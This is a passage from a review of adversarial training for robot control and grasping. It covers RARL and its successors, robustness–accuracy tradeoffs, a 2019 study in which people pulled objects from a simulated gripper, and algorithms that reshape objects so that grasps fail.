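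Part of the 20-point gap probably also comes from familiarity, since the adversarially trained arm had practised against this same opponent and the ordinary arm had never faced a moving one. Training a new adversary against each finished policy would have been a harder and fairer test, and Pinto and colleagues had already done that in 2017. The adversarially trained arm had no advantage against random motion, which fits the suspicion that it had mostly learned to deal with one opponent.

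The benefit did spread in Jian and colleagues' other task, in which a robotic claw had to turn an object by 180 degrees while the adversary interfered with the claw's joints. Each joint received the protagonist's command plus α times the adversary's, with both commands between −1 and 1. They trained the policies in simulation at α = 0.6, then ran them on a real claw 50 times per condition.

| Disturbance of the joints | Size α | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
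|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 0.5 | 88% | 98% |
| Random | 0.8 | 82% | 94% |
| Random | 1.0 | 38% | 92% |
| Trained adversary | 0.5 | 2% | 86% |
| Trained adversary | 0.8 | 0% | 4% |
| Trained adversary | 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

Neither policy had trained on random noise, but with the noise at full strength, the adversarially trained one succeeded in 92% of tries and the ordinary one in 38%. A likely reason the results differ between the two tasks is that joint noise disturbs every movement, while an arm waving at random mostly misses the block.

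### How strong the opponent should be

Jian and colleagues had to choose the 0.6 themselves, and settled on it after many trials. The weakened grip of 2016 was a similar choice. Training against an adversary with no strength is just ordinary training, as Pinto and colleagues point out. An overwhelming adversary prevents the task every time, so the protagonist gets the same poor reward whatever it does and can't learn which actions were better.

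The useful range of adversary force varies widely between tasks. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, capped the force at 0.0005 units for a sensitive two-link pendulum and at 600 for wind blowing on a four-legged robot. On the sensitive tasks, higher forces made the protagonist's policy collapse.

For simple systems, control theory shows where the limit lies. Suppose a system is a distance x from its target, and being off target by some distance costs p times the distance squared. The adversary can shift the system by w but pays γ² × w² for doing so. It therefore maximises p(x + w)² − γ²w², and its best shift is

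w = p × x / (γ² − p)

With p = 1 and a penalty γ² of 10, the adversary shifts the system by about a ninth of x. The shift grows to x at a penalty of 2, which doubles the deviation, and to ten times x at 1.1. Once the penalty falls to 1, there is no best shift, because a larger one always benefits the adversary more. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) gives the general form of this threshold, below which the adversary's disturbances can grow without limit. A small change in the penalty can therefore turn a manageable opponent into an impossible one. Researchers have no such formula for locating the threshold for a simulated walker.

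Training the gripper and the adversary in turns can also lead to a cycle. Suppose a gripper can hold a hammer near the head or near the end of the handle, and an adversary can pull at either end. If the gripper holds the head, the adversary learns to pull the handle. The gripper then moves to the handle, the adversary switches to the head, and the gripper moves back. Each change helps against the current opponent, but the gripper may never find a grip in between that resists both pulls.

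Researchers running the robot experiments report unstable training more than neat loops like this one. Reddi and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar found that RARL can be unstable even on linear systems with quadratic costs, which are about the simplest case.

### Problems that somebody could solve

A zero-sum adversary gains whatever the protagonist loses, so it can learn to make the task impossible. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, where the protagonist was a simulated car that had to merge onto a highway. The adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. After about 20 rounds of training, it had learned to block the lane completely. From then on, the protagonist ended up driving into the end of the ramp, and its reward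 stayed at the lowest possible value.

Their remedy changes what the adversary earns:

adversary's reward = α × (−R) + (1 − α) × V

R is the protagonist's total reward in the situation the adversary has created, and V is the highest possible reward there. Since V is unknown, the researchers estimate it by training another policy, the oracle, in the same situation. With α = 1, the adversary is the earlier zero-sum one. With α = 0.5, it earns half the difference between V and R.

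Suppose the protagonist and the oracle both score 0 when the other car blocks the lane. When the other car drives aggressively instead, the protagonist scores 0.2 and the oracle 0.9. A zero-sum adversary chooses to block the lane, because that gives the protagonist the lower score. With α = 0.5, the adversary earns 0 for blocking and 0.35 for driving aggressively. Yoo and colleagues used a similar scoring rule for scenes in 2026.

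Huang and colleagues also treated training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits first and the other responds. They made the protagonist the leader because, in practice, engineers finish a policy before it faces real conditions. An ordinary update is based on how the protagonist's reward would change if the adversary stayed as it is. The Stackelberg update adds a term for how the adversary would respond to the change and how much that response would reduce the protagonist's reward. In the hammer example, this discourages the gripper from jumping to the other end, because the adversary's next move counts against the jump. The extra term requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the network's size, so the method takes a lot of computation for large networks.

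In the merging task, the new policy moved into the middle lane and then straight on to the far lane, out of the other car's way. It outperformed the alternatives by a wide margin as the researchers varied how aggressively the other car drove. In a simulated lunar lander task where the engines responded late, α values of 0.4 and 0.5 gave the most robust policies, 0 gave fragile ones, and 0.6 and 1 gave over-cautious ones. A zero-sum adversary was therefore too harsh in both tasks. Neither involved a robot handling objects, and each result comes from five training runs.

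### An opponent that starts out clumsy

Reddi and colleagues kept the game zero-sum but made the adversary play badly at first. In their method, QARL, the adversary picks each push with probability proportional to exp(−J/T), where J is the protagonist's reward after that push and T is a number called the temperature. If one push would leave the protagonist with a reward of 10 and another with 4, the adversary picks the more harmful push 51% of the time at a temperature of 100, 73% of the time at 6, and almost always at 1. Economists call this kind of imperfect play bounded rationality.

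Training begins at a high temperature, so the protagonist first learns the task amid nearly random pushes. The program then lowers the temperature towards zero as long as the protagonist's average reward stays above a chosen threshold. If the reward falls below the threshold, the temperature stays where it is or goes back up. The program also limits how much the temperature can change in one step.

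They compared QARL with RARL and three other methods on 15 simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. The table shows changes relative to training with no adversary. The first column appears to give the reward against a new adversary trained to beat the finished policy, although the paper once calls it nominal performance. The second gives the reward with no adversary when properties such as mass or friction are altered.

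| Method | Against a new adversary | With altered physical properties |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with random noise added to the learning steps | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force limit raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force limit raised automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

If that reading of the first column is right, four of the five methods produced policies that withstood an adversary less well than policies trained without one. The automatic force limit is the most informative comparison, because it uses the same kind of schedule as QARL but controls the adversary's strength instead of its skill. It did worse than plain RARL in both columns, so starting with a weak adversary was evidently not enough, possibly because even a weak adversary pushes at the worst moment in the worst direction, whereas a less skilled one gives the protagonist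 a wider range of experience.

The force limit worked better in a maze where the adversary blew wind at a four-legged robot. Policies trained with the limit sometimes reached the goal in winds stronger than any in training. QARL's policy anchored itself with one leg, walked with the others, and withstood winds four times as strong as those in training. RARL's policy did not learn to solve the maze.

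### Making force expensive

*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, March 2026) returned to the ratio central to H-infinity control. Its adversary tries to maximise the protagonist's total cost divided by the sum of the adversary's squared forces. Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. If a push of size 1 causes a cost of 10 and a push of size 2 causes a cost of 30, the ratio falls from 10 to 7.5, and the adversary does better with the smaller push. If the larger push topples the pole and the cost jumps to 60, the ratio rises to 15. Nobody has to choose a penalty for force, as they did in the γ² example, although the experiments still capped the force.

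They tested the method on two balancing tasks with 20 training runs each, far more than most work in this area. The harder task was to balance a pole hinged on top of another pole. Under a steady sideways force of 4 units, the poles fell in 8% of episodes with the method, compared with 54 to 100% with the main alternatives. At 6 units, a stronger force than any used in training, they fell in 78% of episodes with the method and 87 to 100% with the alternatives.

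With a single pole, the method was no better than ordinary training. Its cost with no disturbance was 1.91, against 0.61 for ordinary training and 0.59 for RARL, and it also did worse than both under the largest force. Lee and Lee suggest the method helps most where an unrestrained adversary does most damage. On the double pole, however, ordinary training had about 30 times the new method's cost even with no disturbance. Ordinary training had apparently not mastered the task in the time allowed, so part of the new method's advantage may be faster learning.

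They also trained policies under random forces, a comparison the 2016 experiment lacked. On the double pole, random forces worked better than most of the other alternatives, but the learned adversary clearly prepared the policy better for pushes. Under a steady force of 2 units, the cost was 0.62 after training against the adversary and 2.54 after training under random forces. When the researchers changed the weights of the poles instead, the average costs were 0.89 and 1.28. That difference could easily be chance, so the adversary showed no clear advantage in preparing the policy for a changed body.

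### Easing off when the robot is about to fall

A walker that is already toppling learns little from another shove. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, published in September, therefore take reward away from the adversary whenever the protagonist is in a risky state:

adversary's reward = −(protagonist's reward + risk)

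The risk is a weighted sum of warning signs, such as how far the torso has sunk below a safe height. Because the risk depends on the robot's state and not on the force, the adversary does best by making the robot perform badly without nearly making it fall. In a running task, training against this adversary gave higher and steadier rewards than training against one that ignored the risk. An adversary that pushed harder in risky states made training much less stable.

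The method, called RACER, also changes how the protagonist judges its actions. The protagonist's learning algorithm keeps two estimates of future reward and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating. Under attack, the two estimates diverge and the lower one becomes far too low, so Wu and colleagues add a penalty for large differences between them.

RACER built on QARL and had the highest average score against newly trained adversaries on all four simulated tasks. The evidence is weak because each average comes from only five training runs, which varied widely. On the hopper, RACER scored 190 ± 191, compared with 153 ± 112 for RARL. The t-values for RACER's lead over the next-best adversarial method were only 1.4 on the walker, 0.4 on the hopper and 0.8 on the runner. On the fourth task, balancing a pole, nearly all the leading methods scored about 498.

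The same results raise doubts about QARL. It beat RARL on two of the four tasks and did worse on the other two, always by less than the spread between runs. That is a much smaller advantage than in the 2023 paper, which covered more tasks and twice as many runs. None of these remedies has yet shown a reliable advantage across tasks and laboratories, and the tests used simulated bodies, not robots that grasp.

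### Does the robot lose more than it gains?

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) argued that adversarial training harms a robot's everyday performance more than it improves safety. Their robot followed a person around. One network recognised the hand gestures that switched the robot on and off, and another steered it using LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances.

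Researchers trained versions of a gesture-recognition network on images altered to mislead it, changing each colour value by at most one or two steps out of 255, which is too little for people to see. In seven test scenarios, the network with ordinary training misread two gestures, as did the one trained on one-step changes. The network trained on two-step changes misread 18.

The researchers required a guarantee that the steering network would never drive the robot forward when the scanner showed something directly ahead. Without it, the robot completed all seven scenarios, but a suitably altered scan could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm away. As the researchers made the guarantee stricter, the robot completed five scenarios, then four, then none.

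In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested 456 models, including larger networks and newer training methods. They concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. In simulated driving, most ordinary networks completed 200 runs under familiar conditions without leaving the road, but no network trained against large alterations drove safely.

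The gesture results are more encouraging than that conclusion. The largest network, with ordinary training, recognised 86% of new images and 21% of attacked ones. After the strongest adversarial training, which also disturbed the network's internal weights, it recognised 89% and 90%. A smaller network with ordinary training was still the most accurate on unaltered images, at 94%, but it recognised only 1% of attacked ones. Losing 5 points on unaltered images to gain 89 on attacked ones seems worthwhile, at least if the robot is likely to be attacked.

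In all these experiments, the adversary altered only what the robot sensed. The person's gesture stays the same when the pixels change, so the network has to give the same answer for every slightly altered version of an image. That can make it worse at distinctions it needs to make. A tug on a held object does change the situation, and the right response is to grip differently, which can also help with plain lifting, as it did in 2016. This particular reason for the loss of accuracy therefore doesn't apply to physical forces.

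The broader worry does carry over, because preparing a policy for the worst case can make it worse in the usual one. Balancing Lee and Lee's single pole without disturbance had three times the control cost after adversarial training that it had after ordinary training. The adversarially trained arm of Jian and colleagues performed slightly worse beside a randomly moving neighbour. But the best policies of 2017 lost at most about 1% and sometimes improved. With physical opponents, the loss seems to depend on the task and the adversary's strength. Similarly, Lechner and colleagues found that stricter guarantees reduced their robot's performance more. Their 2022 paper also mentions, as a separate line of research, using human adversaries to improve how robots handle objects.

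## 2019: people who pull objects out of the robot's grip

In 2019, Duan and colleagues tested whether people's experience with objects makes them useful adversaries for a robot that is learning to grasp. People already know, for instance, that a bottle is hard to hold by its cap, while a simulated adversary starts with no knowledge of objects and has to learn by trial and error which pushes dislodge them. The robot and the objects were simulated, and people took part using a keyboard.

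Robots that trained against people lifted objects about 20 percentage points more often than robots that trained without an adversary, and the difference was just as large after a disturbance. The main experiment did not support the researchers' other prediction, that people would make better adversaries than a program.

Earlier work on learning from people had assumed that the person wants to help, by demonstrating the task or correcting mistakes. But people sometimes treat robots unkindly, and the researchers wanted to make use of that behaviour. In a 2019 news release from USC Viterbi, the engineering school where most of the team worked, co-author Stefanos Nikolaidis mentions a Japanese study in which children in a shopping complex repeatedly acted violently towards a robot.

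### Forty-five tries in ten minutes

Twenty-five people took part, and each worked with one of five objects, including a bottle and a stick. On each try, the robot took a camera image, chose a grasp in a single step, closed its gripper and tried to lift the object. If it succeeded, the participant looked at the grasp on the screen and pressed a key to pull the object up, down, left, right, in or out. A session had 45 tries and lasted about ten minutes.

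As in 2016, the robot's network had already learned to grasp without an adversary, so the session only had to improve an existing policy. The participants practised beforehand. Only one of the two players was a network in training, which removes one source of the instability found in simulated contests.

The researchers fixed the strength of the pull, aiming for a force that would break unstable grasps but not stable ones. They don't report its size. Pinto and colleagues had handled the same problem in 2016 by weakening the gripper. Nikolaidis explained in the release that the force needs a limit because if the person breaks the robot's gripper, the robot will fail every time and never learn.

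### A reward based on one real pull

The robot's reward for each try combines two results:

reward = (1 if the robot lifts the object, otherwise 0) − α × (1 if the person then pulls it loose, otherwise 0)

A missed grasp therefore earns 0, a grasp that holds earns 1, and a grasp that the person breaks earns 1 − α. The paper does not give the value of α.

The three cases are nearly the same as in 2016, but the penalty now depends on the result of one person's single pull instead of a network's highest prediction. If the person picks a pull that breaks a certain grip 80% of the time, the reward averages 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, the same as the 2016 label for a predicted chance of 0.8. If they pick one that breaks the same grip only 20% of the time, the average is 0.9, and the robot learns that the grip is almost as good as a firm one.

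The robot learns nothing about the five pulls the person did not try, so the method works well only if the person tends to choose the right one. A person who chose at random would provide a much weaker training signal.

### Results with people, a program and no adversary

For comparison, the researchers trained the robot against a simulated adversary and without any adversary. They measured how often each policy lifted its object and how often the object was still in the gripper after a random disturbance. The table gives averages over the five objects. The last column shows the share of lifted objects that the robot kept hold of, calculated by dividing the second rate by the first.

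| Adversary in training | Lifted the object | Still held it after the disturbance | Share of lifted objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Simulated | 59% | 47% | 79% |
| None | 47% | 26% | 56% |

Both kinds of adversary helped, and the advantage of people over no adversary was statistically significant. Much of that advantage was in plain lifting, as in 2016.

Before the disturbance, the robots trained against people had a success rate 8 points higher than those trained against the simulated adversary. Afterward the lead almost disappeared, because they lost a larger share of the objects they had lifted. This doesn't necessarily mean that their grasps were looser. A policy that can lift objects from more difficult positions will probably hold some of them only just firmly enough, and these are the first to fall. Still, these averages give no evidence that training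 against people taught the robot to hold on more tightly than training against the simulated adversary did.

### The stick and the bottle

Most of the 8-point lead came from one object:

| Adversary in training | Stick: lifted | Stick: after the disturbance | Other four objects: lifted | Other four: after the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 67% | 61% | 42% |
| Simulated | 64% | 54% | 58% | 45% |

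On the stick, people led by 29 points before the disturbance and 13 after it. On the other four objects, they led by 3 points before and trailed by 3 after.

The stick is a special case because only a pull along its length gets it out of the gripper. It has two ends, so at most two of the six keys can work. People see this at once, but an adversarial program has to learn it, and until it does, it will mostly pull in directions that can't free the stick.

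Suppose a weak grip on the stick always gives way to those two pulls and never to the other four. With α = 0.5, the weak grip gets a reward of 0.5 against a person who always pulls along the stick. An adversary that pulls at random breaks the weak grip one time in three, so the grip's average reward is about 0.83. A firm grip gets 1 in both cases. The difference in reward between a firm and a weak grip, which the robot has to learn, is therefore three times as large with the person as with the random adversary.

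A badly held bottle, however, comes loose with almost any pull. If pulling in five of the six directions frees it, a program that pulls at random gives the weak grip an average reward of 0.58, close to the 0.5 that the best pull would give. The person's knowledge of bottles therefore hardly matters here.

A short session makes it even harder for a program to match people at pulling the stick away. If the robot lifts the stick in about half of 45 tries, the adversary can pull about 22 times, or on average fewer than four times in each direction. The shaking adversary of 2016 averaged 160 tries for each of its options. People should therefore have the largest advantage when few attacks work and there is little time to find them. With thousands of tries, a program would presumably learn to pull the stick lengthwise too.

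This explanation fits the results, but it comes from looking at them afterwards, and only one of the five objects showed a large difference. A better test would have compared several objects that have one weak direction with several that have many.

### How well people judge a grip

People have real but limited knowledge of grasping. Maiello, Schepko and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Can Visually Judge Grasp Quality and Refine Their Judgments*, measured it with objects built from ten small cubes of wood and brass. Each object had two marked grips for thumb and forefinger. According to a model of human grasping, one grip was close to the best possible and the other was worse in one way, such as being far from the centre of mass or forcing the hand into an awkward position.

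Twenty-one participants first looked at each object, imagined using both grips and said which was better. They agreed with the model roughly 61% to 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After lifting the objects with both grips, they agreed with it 75% to 83% of the time.

Maiello and colleagues then picked the six objects for which looking had helped least and grasping had improved judgments most. New participants who only looked at these objects judged the grips no better than chance. When they watched videos of someone else using the two grips, they judged about as well as when they used the grips themselves. This is encouraging for a game on a screen, because players who watch the robot lift an object may see it wobble or tilt and learn where the grip is weak.

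But these people were judging grips for their own hands. An awkward wrist position or a blocked view makes a grip worse for a person but doesn't loosen it in a robot's gripper. Of the model's four criteria, only the torque from gripping an object off centre directly affects whether a two-fingered gripper will hold. The participants in the 2019 game also had an easier job in one respect, because they only had to find a pull that worked and could see right away whether it had.

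People do much worse against a walking robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, a 2024 study, 100 volunteers with a background in robotics tried to knock over a simulated four-legged robot. They used joysticks to push its body with up to 100 newtons along each of two axes and to interfere with its steering commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls. Only three made the robot fall, although it had never trained against random pushes.

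In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), a learned adversary under the same limits made the robot fall in an average of 1.4 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the fastest of the three people and 11.5 for the slowest. To make the contest fairer, the program received no information about the robot's joints and could change its action only five times a second. It still had a full course of training beforehand, while the volunteers had a few minutes.

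The two tasks require different skills. A person snatching an object chooses one of six pulls and can usually see why it might work. To topple the walker, an attacker must combine small pushes and steering changes over a second or more, in time with the robot's steps. Everyday experience is little help here. In the same study's standard tests, random pushes also failed to topple the robot in all 1,000 trials, while a learned adversary succeeded every time.

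Both kinds of adversary can also become repetitive. In the grasping game, people tended to keep using the same pull, and they succeeded mostly early in the session. The decline could mean that the robot had learned to resist that pull without getting better at resisting others. In a further experiment with the walker, a learned adversary made the robot fall by pushing it towards its left. After more training against this adversary, the robot withstood such pushes much better, but it was still easy to topple to the right, which a second adversary soon learned to do. The robot became steady on both sides only after training against the second adversary as well.

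### A participant who began to help

One of the 25 participants stopped opposing the robot and started helping it. A program that maximises its own reward wouldn't do this, but it isn't very surprising from a person who has spent several minutes watching the robot try to pick something up.

This kind of help harms training under the 2019 reward rule. The robot earns 1 for a lifted object that stays in the gripper, whether the grip was firm or the person chose a pull that could not break it. Suppose a participant breaks every weak grip in the first half of a session and none in the second. With α = 0.5, weak grips earn 0.5 in the first half and 1 in the second, or 0.75 on average if the robot uses them equally often in both halves. Firm grips earn 1 throughout, so the average difference is 0.25 instead of 0.5. In the second half, weak and firm grips earn the same reward, which therefore depends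 only on lifting, like the label the adversary was supposed to improve on.

The participant's change of sides also weakened the comparison with the simulated adversary, because their results count as those of a human adversary. With about five people per object, one helper can noticeably lower an object's average. Still, leaving the participant out would not have been fair. If some people turn friendly when asked to be hostile, the results for human adversaries should include them.

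In a different kind of game, a person can play both roles. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, let people decide during training whether to be "friendly" or "adversarial". The learners were again simulated, and none of their tasks involved grasping. One had to cross a grid with obstacles, another had to get over a wall and a third had to crawl to a target. About ten times during training, the person looked at the learner's progress and made the task easier, made it harder or left it unchanged.

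The wall example shows why a person's judgement might help. The learner can jump over a low wall, but to get over a high one it must fetch a box and climb on it. An automatic schedule that raised the wall at fixed intervals kept it low for the first 3 million steps. By then the learner was so used to jumping that it failed to adapt when it needed the box. People could look at its progress and change the height sooner.

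Lowering the wall in this game makes the task easier, but the learner's reward is still correct for that easier task. In the snatching game, a gentle pull makes the reward inaccurate, because a weak grip can be rewarded as if it were firm.

There is little evidence for the newer method. Zeng and colleagues describe their user sample as limited, and results on the wall task depended on who set the training schedule. One person's schedule clearly worked better than training on the full task from the start. Another's led to poorer learning along the way and ended with about the same result as training on the full task. Both worked much better than the automatic schedule.

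### One policy for all five objects

In the main experiment, each policy learned to grasp a single object. The researchers also trained one policy on all five objects together, and here the human adversary had a much larger advantage:

| Adversary in training | Lifted the object | Still held it after the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 52% | 34% |
| Simulated | 28% | 22% |

The person in this run was one of the paper's authors, who knew how the reward worked, had far more practice than a volunteer with ten minutes, and wouldn't start helping the robot out of sympathy. The result is therefore better evidence of what an expert adversary can achieve than of what people in general can. There was also only one run of each kind, and the author who chose the pulls had an interest in the outcome.

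A larger gap is plausible with five objects because the simulated adversary has to learn a different weakness for each one from a limited number of pulls, while the person already knows all five. But the gap was 24 points in lifting and only 12 after the disturbance, and the policy trained against the simulated adversary again kept a larger share of what it lifted, 79% against 65%. As in the other experiment, the human adversary mainly increased the number of objects the robot picked up.

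The news release from USC Viterbi concluded from the 52% and 28% figures that "robotic systems learn best from flesh-and-blood adversaries". It did not mention that these figures came from the run with an author or that the experiment with 25 volunteers found no clear advantage over the program. It also gave a success rate of 26.5% for training with a "human collaborator", which does not appear in the paper. The paper's other comparison was with a robot that trained alone, so the study does not show whether an adversary is better than a helpful teacher.

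### Thirty-five training runs

The 25 sessions with people produced 25 trained policies. The other two conditions, the simulated adversary and the robot that trained alone, each had only five training runs, one per object. As with the single runs of 2016, there is no way to tell how much luck affected their results.

The paper's significance test covers all 35 runs, but its estimate of the variation between runs on the same object can come only from the sessions with people. The test therefore assumes that the other two conditions vary by the same amount. That is doubtful, because differences between people add variation only to those sessions.

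A rough calculation shows which conclusions can still hold despite this. Let σ be the standard deviation between repeated runs on the same object, and assume that it is the same everywhere. The average for people comes from 25 runs, so its uncertainty is σ/5, or 0.2σ. The average for each comparison condition comes from five runs, so its uncertainty is σ/√5, or about 0.45σ. The difference between the average for people and a comparison average therefore has an uncertainty of √(0.2² + 0.45²) × σ, or about 0.49σ. To pass the usual 5% threshold here, a difference must be about 2.1 times its uncertainty, which is slightly more than σ.

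The 20-point lead over no adversary passes as long as σ is below about 20 points, which seems likely for runs on the same object. The 8-point lead over the simulated adversary passes only if σ is below 8, and differences in how people pull could easily push it higher. The experiment therefore supports fairly well the conclusion that a human adversary is better than none, but leaves open whether a human is better than a simulated one. It doesn't show that the two are equally good, because an experiment of this size would often miss a true advantage of 8 points.

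Another weakness is that the final test disturbed the grasps in random directions. If these were the same six directions as the pulls in training, a grip on the stick that fails only when the stick is pulled along its length would survive two tests out of three. The people's main advantage was knowing the one direction that matters, and the test seldom used it. Having new volunteers try to break the finished policies' grasps would have been a more demanding test, and closer to what the robot had trained for.

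Training also stopped after 45 tries, or about ten minutes, which is enough to show how quickly a policy improves but not how good it eventually becomes. Ten minutes is a sensible limit for a volunteer, but a simulated adversary can continue overnight at almost no cost. At 13 seconds per try, a person would need about 40 hours to match the 11,000 grasps of the adversarial training in 2016. A laboratory choosing between the two would want to compare ten minutes with a person to several hours with a program, which the study did not do.

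Finally, the experiments used no physical robot. In a simulator, researchers set the exact strength of each pull and the amount of friction. A person tugging at a real object would unintentionally vary the force, angle and timing. This could make the training signal noisier, but it could also expose weaknesses that six fixed pulls can't. The person could also feel how firmly the gripper is holding, which isn't possible through a keyboard.

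Nikolaidis said in the 2019 release that he hoped to have the system working on a real arm within a year, but warned that friction and noise in the joints could disrupt it. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on a physical robot. The 2022 project ran only in simulation, and Nikolaidis later worked on finding failures in vision-language-action models.

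## 2019 to 2025: objects whose shape is chosen to make grasps fail

The adversaries of 2016 and 2019 acted on an object that the robot was already holding. Other researchers wrote programs that design the object itself so that grasps that look sound fail. Often the object's weight or the squeeze of the fingers is enough to dislodge it, without anyone pulling. These programs need a limit on the shapes they can choose, just as a snatching arm needs a limit on its force, because otherwise they could make every object wider than the gripper. Most of the researchers therefore keep the new shape close to that of an ordinary object.

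Jeffrey Mahler and colleagues had already used difficult shapes in *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017), a grasp planner that learns from simulated data. They 3D-printed eight objects with features such as smooth, curved surfaces and called their geometry adversarial, but they chose the objects by hand.

### A cube with no opposite faces

Wang, Tseng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, generated the shapes automatically. They define an adversarial object as one that resembles a given object but is much harder for a particular planner to grasp. Two of their three algorithms move the corners of opposite faces, one at random and one systematically. The third uses a neural network that learns to generate whole classes of shapes. Graspability, as calculated by an earlier version of Dex-Net, fell by 11 to 36%, depending on the algorithm and the kind of object. Moving the corners at random worked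 at least as well as moving them systematically on all three kinds of object.

The simplest example is a cube that Evan Ackerman described in an IEEE Spectrum article, which Low (2019) reposted as *Adversarial Objects Train Robots To Improve Ability To Grasp*. Three of the cube's faces have shallow pyramids, the shallowest with a slope of 10 degrees, and the opposite faces are flat. No matter how a two-fingered gripper grasps the cube, one finger presses on a slope, and the cube tends to twist and slip out. The planner had predicted that every grasp would succeed, but only 13% of grasps on the real cubes and on similar objects with 14 faces did.

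The slope alone doesn't explain so many failures. If the fingers close straight towards each other, part of the force on the sloping side acts along the surface, and friction has to resist it. On a 10-degree slope, this requires a coefficient of friction of at least 0.18, the tangent of the angle. With a coefficient of 0.5, 92% of the finger's usual friction is left to carry weight. With 0.2, less than half is left, and with 0.17 the finger slips as soon as it squeezes. The gripper in these trials touched the objects only at points, and the researchers found the shapes hard to pick up when they wore thimbles on two fingers. Softer fingertips with more grip would probably have held the shallowest slope much better.

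### Two thousand evolved shapes

In *EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset*, Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2020) set out to create shapes that range from easy to hard to grasp. A small neural network defines each shape by determining which points in space lie inside it. A program repeatedly alters and combines these networks, then sorts the resulting shapes into a grid by complexity and difficulty. When a cell is full, the program discards the shape that is most like the others.

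To score a shape's difficulty, the program samples 100 two-fingered grasps of it and rates each grasp with a version of Ferrari and Canny's quality measure. The score is the 75th percentile of these ratings, a method from Wang, Tseng and colleagues. The final set has 2,331 shapes.

The researchers printed 49 of them and had a robot try to lift each one 20 times. A network trained on hand-labelled pictures of objects chose the grasps. The robot succeeded in 58% of tries overall, 69% on the seven objects rated easiest and 40% on the seven rated hardest. The rating was a fair guide on average but badly wrong for some objects. Several objects rated easy, including round ones, slipped away because the network placed the fingers too high. Some knobbly objects rated hard stayed in the gripper because its silicone fingertips moulded around the bumps.

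### Reshaping an object around one grasp

The 2019 algorithms tried to make an object hard to hold from every side. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AdvGrasp*, attack one grasp at a time. Their program starts with an object and a grasp that can lift it, then reshapes the object to weaken that grasp. It looks for the shape with the lowest value of

lift capability + 10,000 × grasp stability + 50 × roughness

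Lift capability is the object's weight divided by the finger force needed to support it. Grasp stability is Ferrari and Canny's worst-case measure. The roughness term penalises jagged surfaces to keep the object looking plausible.

The program changes only the shape, but this also moves the centre of mass. If the centre of mass of a 1 kg object moves 1 cm further from the line between the fingertips, gravity adds about 0.1 newton-metres of torque. Changes near the fingers tilt the surface, which leaves less friction to hold the object, as on the cube. The program finds these changes by surrounding the object with a cage of control points and moving them at random, generally keeping the moves that lower the total. It then halves the spacing of the points and repeats the process to make finer changes.

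Wang, Han and colleagues tested 20 objects in simulation, with up to ten two-fingered and five three-fingered grasps for each. A grasp failed if the object shifted by more than 2 cm or turned by more than 10 degrees. They measured the least grip force needed to lift 1 kg, the greatest mass the gripper could lift at 50 newtons per finger, and the strongest brief push a 1 kg object could withstand whichever of 50 directions it came from. The table gives averages over the 20 objects.

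| Measure | Two fingers: original | Two fingers: reshaped | Three fingers: original | Three fingers: reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least grip force to lift 1 kg | 19.8 N | 26.1 N | 11.8 N | 19.9 N |
| Greatest mass lifted | 3.6 kg | 3.1 kg | 5.8 kg | 3.1 kg |
| Greatest push withstood | 32.8 N | 21.6 N | 43.0 N | 27.4 N |

Resistance to pushes fell by about a third with both grippers. With each gripper, it fell for 16 of the 20 objects, but a few objects became easier to hold. In the three-fingered gripper, for example, a marker pen withstood 15 newtons before it was reshaped and 40 newtons afterwards. The program minimised a calculated score, and a lower score did not always mean a weaker grasp in the simulator.

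The researchers did not compare these shapes with random changes of the same size. They had kept only grasps that could lift the original object, so almost any change to the surface under the fingers might have weakened those grasps. The robot also had no chance to look at the new shape and choose another grasp. Doing so might not always have helped, since a separate neural network for rating grasps failed to identify many of the weakened grasps as bad.

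They printed a soup can and a lotion bottle in original and reshaped versions and filled each with lead balls until it weighed 1 kg. With the same grip force, the gripper lifted both originals and dropped both reshaped versions. The demonstration covered only two objects, and its outcome also depends on where the lead sat inside them.

### Searching for shapes that defeat a planner

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, let the robot respond to each new shape. Their adversary is a search program that needs to know only how often the policy succeeds, while other red-teaming methods also search over whole scenes. For grasping, the target was Contact-GraspNet, a neural network that proposes grasps from a 3D scan. The search works as follows:

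1. A program marks 25 points on a 3D model of the object. GPT-4o, a model of images and text, receives labelled pictures and selects a group of points to move, called handles. Its instructions give priority to realistic shapes and then to shapes likely to cause a grasp to fail. A person can also select the handles. Other points, called anchors, stay fixed.
2. The program moves the handles by small random amounts. It then calculates how the rest of the surface should stretch and bend to follow them smoothly, and produces ten new shapes in this way.
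3. In simulation, the planner tries to grasp each shape 64 times, with the object in slightly different positions. The planner's weights do not change.
4. The program copies the shapes with the lowest success rates, moves a random half of their handles again and tests the results.
5. After ten rounds, it returns the shape with the lowest success rate.

The grasp test resembles the one from 2016. The robot lifts the object and moves it 10 cm sideways and back, and the grasp fails if the object slips out. One search takes half an hour to four hours on a single graphics card.

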